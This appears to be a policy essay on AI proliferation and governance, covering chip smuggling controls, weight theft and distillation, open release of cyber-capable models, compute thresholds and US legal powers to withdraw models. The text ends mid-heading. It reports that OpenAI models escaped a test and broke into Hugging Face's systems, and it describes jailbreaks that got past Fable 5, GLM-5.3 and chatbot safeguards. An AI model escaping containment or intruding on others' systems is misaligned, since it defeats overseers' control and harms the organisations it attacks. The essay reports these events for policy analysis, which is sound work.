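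Light in optical fibre travels only about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the chip is probably within 1,000 kilometres. That smaller limit is an estimate rather than a proof, because someone could use a faster radio link. Systems that assume ordinary internet delays are even easier to fool, because a cheat can lease a fast, direct cable to make a distant chip look closer. With several landmarks, the chip must lie where all the circles overlap. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) reports one test on rented cloud chips in which this method accepted the true site and rejected 9 of 11 false ones.

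A slow reply proves very little, because the chip may be far away, the network may be busy, or the owner may have delayed the message. Delay can make a chip seem farther from a landmark but never closer, so an honest owner in Singapore can prove the chip is not in China, while a smuggler in Shanghai can produce only an ambiguous result. A regulator can send an inspector when the result is ambiguous or the chip never replies. A chip that never replies may just be in a warehouse, since the method works only after someone installs and connects it.

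A fast reply shows only that something holding the chip's key is nearby. Someone with physical access might extract the key and leave it in Singapore while the chip went to China. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose reducing this risk by identifying each chip from small physical differences. A correct location also does not show who is using the chip, so these checks would not detect a Chinese company renting it.

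Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million and the landmarks up to $12.5 million a year, a trivial sum for Nvidia. They also suggest asking owners to send randomly chosen chips to an American embassy within 24 to 48 hours. If a tenth of a buyer's chips were missing, a request for 20 chips would include at least one missing chip about 88 percent of the time.

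### The Chip Security Act

A bipartisan bill, the Chip Security Act, would require the Commerce Department to make exporters secure advanced chips against diversion within a year of its passage. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026. Timed messages are one permitted method, but the department could accept periodic audits instead. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the committee's text does not require the audits to be random or at short notice, so an owner might have time to prepare. This is a serious weakness in light of the Super Micro case.

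The main industry group called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could meet them (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia has since announced that foreign companies renting out its chips must install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report the chips' location.

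In early December 2026, congressional leaders agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that they also included a ban on selling chips of the B200's generation to China for at least 18 months. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so both measures will probably become law.

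### China's response

The Chinese government rejects the controls, saying the United States is misusing national security arguments to hold back a competitor. It filed a complaint at the World Trade Organization in December 2022, and the United States replied that the organisation was not the right place to judge national security questions. China has also restricted its own exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics.

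The Chinese government is suspicious of location checks too. In July 2025, while Congress was considering the first version of the Chip Security Act, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip contained a backdoor that would let outsiders track it or shut it down. Nvidia denied it. As the CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* explains, the act cannot be read as requiring a kill switch. Supporters stress this point, but it is unlikely to persuade a government that already distrusts American hardware.

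After the United States lifted its restrictions on the H20, China limited imports of the chip. This suggests that the Chinese government was willing to accept less compute for a while to build up its own chip industry.

### Have the controls slowed China?

The controls have almost certainly reduced the amount of compute in China. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, mainly because Huawei cannot get enough high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI also expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until 2030. Smuggling on the scale Epoch AI describes is further evidence of a shortage, since buyers have sometimes paid up to twice the normal price.

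IFP estimated that if the United States banned all chip exports to China in 2026 and nobody smuggled any, it would gain 31 times as much new AI compute as China. If it allowed sales of the B30A, a less powerful version of Nvidia's newest chips, the ratio would fall below four. The first figure is too high because smuggling continues, but the estimates show that legal sales could matter more than smuggled ones.

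It is harder to say how much the shortage has slowed Chinese AI models. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained its V3 model on only 2,048 H800s, after redesigning its methods to cope with the slow links between the chips. Critics of the controls took this as proof that scarcity had made Chinese engineers more efficient. Their argument is partly convincing, since the links were slow only because of the 2022 rule. But other developers could copy the methods once DeepSeek had published them, and those with more chips would gain more. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said earlier that year that the company's problem was the chip embargo, not money. A congressional committee also concluded that DeepSeek had used restricted Nvidia chips, so V3 may not show what a company can do without them.

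Huang argued in December 2025 that the restrictions had not slowed China's progress, but his company, Nvidia, loses sales because of them. The stronger argument against the controls is that Chinese chipmakers gain customers whenever Nvidia cannot sell. Huawei made about 200,000 AI chips in 2024 and was aiming for 400,000, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. China was already subsidising its chip industry before the controls began in 2022, but they probably made that effort more urgent and gave Huawei a more secure market.

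Controls on chipmaking machines limit how quickly Huawei can take advantage of that market. These machines are also harder to smuggle than chips, because they are huge, there are few of them, and they need regular servicing by their makers. A third measure attached to the defence bill, the Match Act, would restrict more machines and require companies such as ASML to get American permission before servicing restricted ones in China.

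## The spread of model weights and methods

Chip controls can slow the training of new models, but a trained model is a file that can be copied. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai published GLM-5.3, a model with 320 billion adjustable values, or weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At one byte per weight, the file is 320 gigabytes, and a connection of one gigabit per second can copy it in about 43 minutes. Outsiders can steal weights or download published ones. Rivals can also distil a model by training their own on its outputs, or learn its training methods from papers and former employees.

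### Theft

A thief who copies the weights gets the whole model. No developer appears to have publicly reported the theft of a frontier model's weights in 2025 or 2026, but this is weak evidence that no thefts occurred. Copying leaves the original file in place, so a company may not notice a theft, and if it does notice, it has reasons not to disclose it.

There was an earlier leak in 2023, when Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers and someone posted the weights on a public forum about a week later. "All it takes is one person to leak the model," Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, warned that summer in CyberScoop's *Does the world need an arms control treaty for AI?*

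Developers can at least slow the copying of weights. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, said in May 2025 that it had begun limiting the flow of data out of the systems that hold its weights. A limit of one megabyte per second would stretch a 43-minute copy to almost four days, giving a security team more time to notice.

### Distillation

Developers sell their models' answers to customers, so a competitor can distill a model without breaking into the developer's systems. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic does not allow access to Claude from China.

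By September, Anthropic had attributed more than 23 million exchanges with Claude between May and July to Moonshot alone, according to the Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*. Anthropic also said Moonshot had forwarded nearly 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days, presented Claude's replies as its own, and used the exchanges for training. On 8 September, American government agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from American models.

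Nobody outside these companies knows how much they gained. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the disclosures do not measure how much distillation has contributed to Chinese AI. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* says the same of Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, so its account warrants some caution. A company that distils a model also still needs chips and skilled engineers.

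Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, thinks distillation is very hard to stop completely but worth the effort to slow down, according to Adevărul's *Mii de conturi false, folosite pentru accesarea modelelor Anthropic*. To end it, a developer would have to stop selling access to its models.

### Open release

The clearest case of open release involves a capability that another company was trying to restrict. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it called the first model able to build sophisticated cyber exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws) from start to finish on its own. Anthropic gave access only to trusted defenders, through a programme called Project Glasswing.

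In August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and warned that it was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company delayed publishing the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. It then released the weights under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them.

Anthropic's tests suggest that GLM-5.3 had roughly caught up with Mythos Preview on one important task, building complete exploits for a browser component. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 of 410, according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026). *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got around GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests.

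Z.ai had trained the model to refuse malicious tasks and added systems to screen requests and monitor its work, according to the reporters Baptista and Chen. But Z.ai can screen and monitor only the copies it runs itself, and anyone with the weights can weaken the refusals by training the model further. The British government's AI Security Institute stresses in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a developer who publishes weights permanently loses the ability to withdraw the model or block a user.

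### Papers and staff

In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and kept most of the method secret. In January 2025 DeepSeek published a similar model, R1, and a paper explaining how it had trained R1 by rewarding correct answers to problems with checkable solutions. Within days, researchers at Berkeley reproduced the basic effect in a small model that solved number puzzles, using about $30 of computing.

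People also take methods with them when they change jobs. In June 2025 Meta named eleven recruits to its new AI laboratory, most of them from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Such moves transfer the tacit knowledge that Khan's customers lacked, and they are usually legal. But in January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing thousands of pages of confidential documents about the company's AI computing systems while secretly working with Chinese technology companies.

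### How far open models trail

The usual way to measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones is to take an open-weight model's test score and find when a closed model first reached it. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, did this for general ability. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model is released, and none had been by 3 December, when it stood at 93 days.

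Epoch AI averages the lag over time and allows for uncertainty in the scores. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs its own tests of individual models. The newest estimate for cyber skills alone comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

| Source and date | Ability | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro (best overall) | 3 months |
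| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Amazon Ergo (best American) | 6 months |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General | Best available each day | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI, April 2026 | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |

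The shortest estimates of how far open models lag are probably too low. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 tests and finds a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. Leading companies also hold back some of their strongest models, so the comparison omits them.

The trend is unclear. Epoch AI's average was three months for the period from 2023 to October 2025 and rose to four months in early 2026, but AISI's estimate for cyber skills fell from the 6 to 10 months it measured in 2025.

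An average lag is also little help in predicting when open models will match a sudden jump in one ability. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reports that in July Kimi K3 failed to gain full control of the target in any of 41 exploit tasks, while the best closed models did so in 20 on average. Within weeks, GLM-5.3 could gain full control of a target.

### The falling cost of a fixed capability

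Training a model of any given ability becomes cheaper as methods improve. Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months, which is nearly a threefold fall each year. A later estimate, from late 2025, was about sixfold a year. If a model costs *C* to train today and the cost halves every *h* months, a group with a budget of *B* can afford it after

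*h* × log₂(*C* / *B*) months.

Suppose a model costs $100 million to train and a group has $1 million. If better methods halve the cost every eight months, the group has to wait about 53 months. If they cut the cost sixfold a year, it halves about every 4.6 months and the wait is 31 months. Cheaper chips would shorten both waits. Both estimates assume that the group gets the better methods, which may not happen if developers keep them secret. Falling costs also weaken laws that apply only above a fixed amount of training compute.

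Running a capable model is getting cheaper too. On cyber tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and estimated $0.28 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which came out five months later. The percentage saving was much smaller for a second pair of models, at $15.17 against $6.12. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a finding from August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year.

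The measurements suggest that a control on who can train a given model might hold against small groups for two and a half to four and a half years. A control on who can use its abilities lasts only until someone publishes an equivalent model, which now happens roughly three to ten months after the first public release of a closed model. The shorter period is what matters for most kinds of misuse, because small groups can download what a rich company has trained. That period would lengthen if the few companies that publish near-frontier models stopped doing so. A developer can also gain some time by delaying its own release, unless its rivals develop the same abilities first.

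### Encryption in the 1990s

American export limits on encryption software were based on the length of the secret key, because each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker may have to try. From 1992, American companies could easily export certain products with 40-bit keys, which allow about 1.1 trillion possible keys, while American customers could buy much stronger versions. By 1995 computing had become cheaper but the limit had not changed, and a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke a message protected by the 40-bit export version of Netscape's web browser in eight days, using computers at his workplace and nearby institutions.

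The export rules covered software on disk but not code printed in books, so MIT Press published the code of Zimmermann's program PGP as a book in 1995. Two years later, volunteers in Europe scanned the printed code of a newer version and rebuilt the program.

Foreign companies were also writing encryption software. A 1999 survey by researchers at George Washington University found 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. American firms complained that they were losing sales, and online shops needed strong encryption to protect payments. A federal appeals panel ruled in 1999 that the government's limits on publishing source code violated free speech, although the court later agreed to rehear the case. In January 2000 the Clinton administration allowed companies to export most retail encryption products of any key length after a single review.

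The export controls had slowed the use of strong encryption in ordinary products, but they did not keep it from foreigners who wanted it. AI weights are as easy to copy as encryption software, but harder to use. PGP ran on a home computer, whereas GLM-5.3 needs about five H100 chips just to hold its weights and working data, so a limit on chips can still restrict how many copies someone runs. Encryption also mainly protects its users, so the government could drop the controls without helping many attackers. It is much less certain that controls on a model that writes exploits could be dropped as safely.

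### Restriction or resilience

Some writers want to keep the most dangerous capabilities from spreading for as long as possible. Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Wang, the founder of an AI data company. They propose tracking advanced chips, protecting model weights from theft, and having AI companies detect malicious users, much as DNA suppliers screen orders for dangerous sequences. These measures are aimed at terrorists and small hostile states. The three expect great powers to restrain each other by threatening to sabotage AI projects that go too far.

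Scharre suggested licensing the data centres that train powerful models and offering cooperating countries easier access to those models for peaceful work. The plan resembles the bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In the same article, Robichaud questioned whether countries would need such an offer when companies were already eager to sell AI to everyone. Scharre's plan looked more practical in 2023, when the leading laboratories were moving away from open release. A country is less likely to accept conditions now that it can download a model only a few months behind the leading ones.

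AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that AI has no input as easy to withhold as enriched uranium, and that export controls only give a country time before others catch up. It recommends relying on existing regulators and standards bodies instead. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that restricting AI to a few organisations would be very hard to enforce, and would also concentrate power and create single points of failure. They favour resilience, meaning stronger defences so that society can cope when harmful users get capable models.

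The measurements support the critics' claim that restriction is temporary, but a delay of a few months can still be valuable. Fasano and colleagues report that defenders in Project Glasswing used their head start to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. However, users are not protected until they install the fixes. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had produced working exploits for six Firefox releases, at a cost of about $1,000 each, from security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users.

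A head start is much less useful against biological weapons, because improving disease surveillance or building vaccine factories takes years. The proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues would need a far longer delay for these weapons, and protecting the weights of American models will not provide one if another company publishes a model with the same abilities.

Restriction can also drive users to open models. When the American government blocked foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026, the company suspended the model worldwide. *How Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown could help China's Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground*, in the South China Morning Post, describes the opportunity this gave Chinese rivals.

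Some evidence also supports the case for resilience. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, as saying that systems which stop one attack can then fend off millions more. A critic, Papadatos, replies that a criminal gang can change its tactics in a week while a hospital cannot. This is a serious problem for relying on defences alone, since the organisations least able to defend themselves are often the slowest to update.

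AI Frontiers also goes too far when it treats AI as impossible to withhold. According to Transformer, DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng told investors in July that he needed 200,000 Huawei chips to train a frontier model and could get only 16,000. Few companies can train a model close to the frontier, so governments could probably lengthen the lag by persuading those companies not to publish their most dangerous models. Z.ai objects that a handful of closed-model companies would then decide who gets the best defensive tools. This is a real drawback, but it is easier to accept for one dangerous ability over a few months than for AI in general. Z.ai accepted a delay of two weeks, which is less time than many organisations take to install a security update.

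## Legal powers over frontier AI models

A company that keeps a model on its own servers can switch it off within hours, but nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published. A government with legal power over the company can therefore withdraw a model that the company hosts. The United States first did this in June 2026, ten days after President Trump signed an executive order that disclaimed any licensing of AI models.

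### The June order on early access

The White House's order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary scheme with AI developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their cyber capabilities. A developer may ask whether its model is covered and give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The government and the developer choose those partners together. Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence or permit for new models.

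Officials finished the framework around 1 August, but the White House has not published it. Sources told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that it covers only closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. During the review, developers would have to keep the model in a high-security environment and log who uses it.

Leaving out open models matters less while the best American ones are months behind closed models, but the omission would become serious if an American company published a leading model.

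### How the Commerce Department withdrew two models

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards for public use, while Mythos 5 has fewer and was available only to trusted defenders. In a letter three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) announced that the company would disable both models for everyone. Anthropic later explained that it could not reliably check nationality in real time.

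The letter relied on export law. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department require a licence to send dual-use goods, software or technology abroad. It normally does so through public rules, but BIS, its export control agency, can also notify a company by private letter that a particular transaction needs a licence, effective immediately. BIS had mostly used these "is informed" letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of the June letter unprecedented, because it covered every foreigner in the world.

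It reached foreigners inside the United States through a rule on "deemed exports", which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign person as exporting it to that person's country. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers the legal framework plausible on its face but doubts that it covers everything Anthropic had to switch off. Model weights fit the definition of technology best. But customers never receive the weights, so controlling the release of weights would affect only Anthropic's foreign staff, perhaps including researchers needed to fix the problem.

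The government could argue instead that using the model is itself an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this a considerable stretch, since BIS had long treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. The department might reply that users can distil a model from its answers. But the deemed-export rule exempts ordinary software in its finished, machine-readable form, even though an engineer can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. So the possibility of distillation seems a weak reason to treat AI models more strictly.

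Rozenshtein suggests a narrower theory, that a particular answer, such as instructions for a cyberattack, could be controlled technology. This theory would justify a complete ban only if Anthropic's filters could not block such answers. The letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, did not mention particular answers. It cited a rule on military-intelligence users in a few countries, including Russia and China, but the letter applied to citizens of every country.

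A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the directive in court on 23 June, but the department withdrew the directive a week later. The legal questions may stay open for some time, since the 2018 act exempts export decisions from the ordinary law on judicial review of agencies. A company that receives such a letter would have to argue that the department had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, and it would be suing an agency whose goodwill it needs.

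### The disputed jailbreak

The government acted on a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards (a "jailbreak"). David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the technique could produce a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the researchers had found only minor flaws that other public models could also find.

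Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes one case in which the jailbroken model wrote code to exploit a flaw. Anthropic gave the same task to eight other models, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5, and all produced an equivalent demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but outsiders could check it, and more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made a similar argument in an open letter. The government has published no evidence of its own. Based on what is public, withdrawing the model looks disproportionate, though officials may have known something they could not disclose.

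The government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. The public regained access to Fable 5 the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also stops a larger number of harmless requests. The company had also agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* objects that the two sides negotiated these terms privately, so other developers still don't know what would get their own models suspended.

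### GPT-5.6 and licensing in practice

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. At the government's request, it released the model only to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these events amount to licensing and contradict the June order. They contradict the order's policy but do not violate its legal terms, because section 3(c) limits only its own section and Commerce used a separate statute. But a developer that had just watched a competitor lose its two best models had good reason to agree to any request. The centre is right in practice about the most capable closed models, although two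 cases in one month are too few to show how the government would treat a company that refused.

Secrecy makes this power harder to check. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists what outsiders still did not know in October, including which models the framework covers and whether developers may share them with foreign governments. The centre's article, also by Conner, describes a hypothetical case in which the White House gives one political party early access to a new model and denies it to the other. There is no evidence that this has happened. The fear of favouritism has some basis, however, because the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk and was already fighting the company in court over that decision.

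Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) describes the non-profit's lawsuit for the documents, filed on 1 September. On 30 October the government replied that it had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and would release none. It cited national security and commercial confidentiality, among other grounds. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), the records include the seven-page framework and 28 messages to AI companies naming partners cleared for early access.

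Some secrecy is reasonable, because publishing a detailed test of hacking skills could help attackers. But companies can follow a public threshold without seeing the classified methods behind it. De Mooy (2026) points out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that export rules long worked this way, with published limits on encryption key length and computer speed. Heath (2026) objects more broadly in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* that the June order relies on executive discretion and bypasses ordinary rulemaking.

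The Atlantic Council proposes requiring the government to make a written finding of broad, ongoing harm before suspending a public model, and to send the finding to congressional committees within 48 hours. The suspension would expire after 30 days unless new evidence justified renewing it. The government's AI testing centre, CAISI, would assess the model, and BIS could act only on CAISI's findings. This would be a clear improvement, but CAISI is not ready for the job. It has no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to El Comercio's *Crece la preocupación por la seguridad de la IA en EE. UU*, which draws on Associated Press reporting. CAISI has also stopped publishing its reports.

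### Rules written in advance

The European Union, California and New York have taken a different approach, with published duties that apply before anything goes wrong.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for models that pose "systemic risk" (presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP) | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, with extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and with more than $500 million in annual revenue |
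| Main duties | Technical documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of training data; for systemic-risk models, also testing, risk reduction, security and incident reports | A published safety framework (large developers), a report with each new frontier model, incident reports within 15 days, and protection for whistleblowers | A published safety framework and incident reports within 72 hours |
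| Who enforces it | The European Commission, through its AI Office; fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The state attorney general; up to $1 million per violation | The state attorney general, with a new office in the financial regulator; up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
| Where it stands | Duties since August 2025 and fines since August 2026; models released before the duties began have until August 2027 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

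None of these laws requires approval before release. The EU's is the strongest, because the Commission can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. The two state laws rely mainly on publicity. In California a large developer chooses its own safety measures, and the state can fine it for failing to follow them. The threat of a fine discourages false promises but has little effect on a company that promises little. Even so, incident reports give officials information that the company might otherwise withhold.

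LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* explains that the EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" only for AI systems, meaning models set up for particular uses, although developers of the underlying models must report such incidents too. A voluntary code of practice fills part of this gap by setting reporting deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. Most of the leading American developers signed the code's safety chapter, but Meta refused.

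The state laws also face opposition from the federal government. Orrick's *5 Things to Know About Trump's AI Executive Order* (2025) describes an order of December 2025 that directs the attorney general to sue states over AI laws and ties some federal funding to state policy. The Justice Department has since joined a lawsuit by the AI company xAI against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so the administration needs a court ruling or an act of Congress.

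### Why compute thresholds wear out

Legislators chose compute thresholds because developers can estimate compute before training starts and a high threshold exempts small companies. LawAI recommends using compute thresholds as a first filter, complemented by tests of what models can do.

Better training methods wear these thresholds down. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), then after *t* years a developer can match a model that first took 10²⁶ FLOP with

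compute needed = 10²⁶ / 6ᵗ.

The compute needed to train a model of the same ability falls to about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP after one year and about 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two. It drops below even the EU's threshold after about 15 months, or about 27 months under the slower estimate of a halving every eight months.

DeepSeek's V3 was already below both thresholds in December 2024. It used 37 billion of its adjustable values for each word fragment and trained on 14.8 trillion fragments, so the usual formula puts its training compute at about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Distillation makes the problem worse.

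The 10²⁶ threshold now misses some of the most capable models as well as imitations of older ones. On 4 December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. If California counts operations in the same way, Anthropic did not have to publish the state's required report for most of its new models. It would still need a general safety framework as long as at least one of its models is above the threshold. Kaplan added that public estimates of the models' training compute were typically too high, so regulators can't rely on outside estimates to determine who is covered.

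How to revise a compute threshold depends on its purpose. If it is meant to catch a fixed ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, it should fall as efficiency improves, and the law will cover more and more developers. A threshold aimed at capabilities nobody has yet built or understood should instead rise as the most advanced models use more compute, and older models can drop out, so a single number cannot serve both purposes. The European Commission can change its threshold without a new act, and can also designate a model below it as a systemic risk. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year from 2027, but they take effect only if the legislature adopts them.

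Testing what models can do avoids this problem, and the June order takes this approach for cyber skills. But a developer learns the result only after it has paid for the training, and the testers must think of which dangerous abilities to look for. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating large AI developers as companies, whatever models they build. Regulators could then examine a company's security and its use of unreleased models, and the company would keep its duties even if it trained a model more efficiently. This approach would miss small companies, which can also build dangerous models, especially by distilling larger ones.

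A law could combine the two approaches by placing standing duties on big developers and adding duties for any company's model that passes a published capability test. The revenue thresholds in California and New York are a step towards this, but both states' laws also apply only to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, so neither would cover a rich company whose models were all trained with less.

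### The lawsuit to halt frontier development

On 12 November 2026, non-profit groups including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want a court to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*. The suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites warnings by the companies' leaders that the technology could threaten humanity.

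California's unfair competition law covers "unfair" practices even if no other law bans them, and it lets judges order a company to stop. But private plaintiffs must show that they have already lost money or property. An advocacy group may be able to count staff time diverted to dealing with the practice as such a loss, as the state's supreme court accepted in 2023 in a case against an insurer. Judges can also decline to issue orders that would require them to make complex economic policy, and an order halting an industry's research is a very clear example. AI companies may also argue that the legislature considered the danger when it passed SB 53 and chose disclosure over prohibition.

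The suit will therefore probably not stop AI development, and an order against five companies would leave their foreign competitors free to continue. The suit could still matter if it gets far enough for the plaintiffs to demand internal documents on what the companies know about the risks.

Companies may also challenge regulation in court. Judges have not settled whether model weights are speech, a question similar to the 1990s dispute over encryption code. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any licensing system should include free speech protections whatever the answer. When the government licenses speech, these protections are usually clear standards, quick decisions, a right to go to court, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. The June letter gave Anthropic none of them. The Supreme Court also expects clear authority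 from Congress when an agency makes decisions of great economic importance, which is another reason to doubt that export law can support a general licensing system.

### Prospects in the new Congress

Democrats will control both houses from January 2027 and have promised to investigate AI companies and the administration. Senator Maggie Hassan, the incoming chair of the Senate's homeland security committee, plans an early hearing on AI risks. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* reports that government auditors bypassed the safeguards of four popular chatbots and got information from each in under 12 hours that could be used in an attack.

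The FRONTIER Act may be the most developed proposal. Lau and colleagues report that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting it to override only state laws less strict than the federal one. The new version would also expand incident reporting and require audits when companies use AI to build better AI with little human involvement. Trahan's Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not agreed to the changes. Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, is an early attempt to address the government's power to restrict a model. Even Anthropic, after its experience in June, wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

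Passing a law will be harder than holding hearings. Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes to reach a final vote, so they will need at least four Republicans. If President Trump vetoed a bill, overriding him would take two thirds of each house, which means about 31 Republicans in the House of Representatives and 11 in the Senate. He might well veto a bill that limited his own discretion over AI models. Congress could avoid a veto by attaching the limits to legislation he wants, as it is doing with the chip controls in the defence bill.

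## Voluntary restraint by AI companies

No American law stops an AI company from training a more capable model as soon as it can. In the autumn of 2026, the heads of several leading companies said publicly that they should slow down. Voluntary restraint depends on professional norms and reputation, because a company can usually drop a pledge without penalty.

### Amodei's September essay

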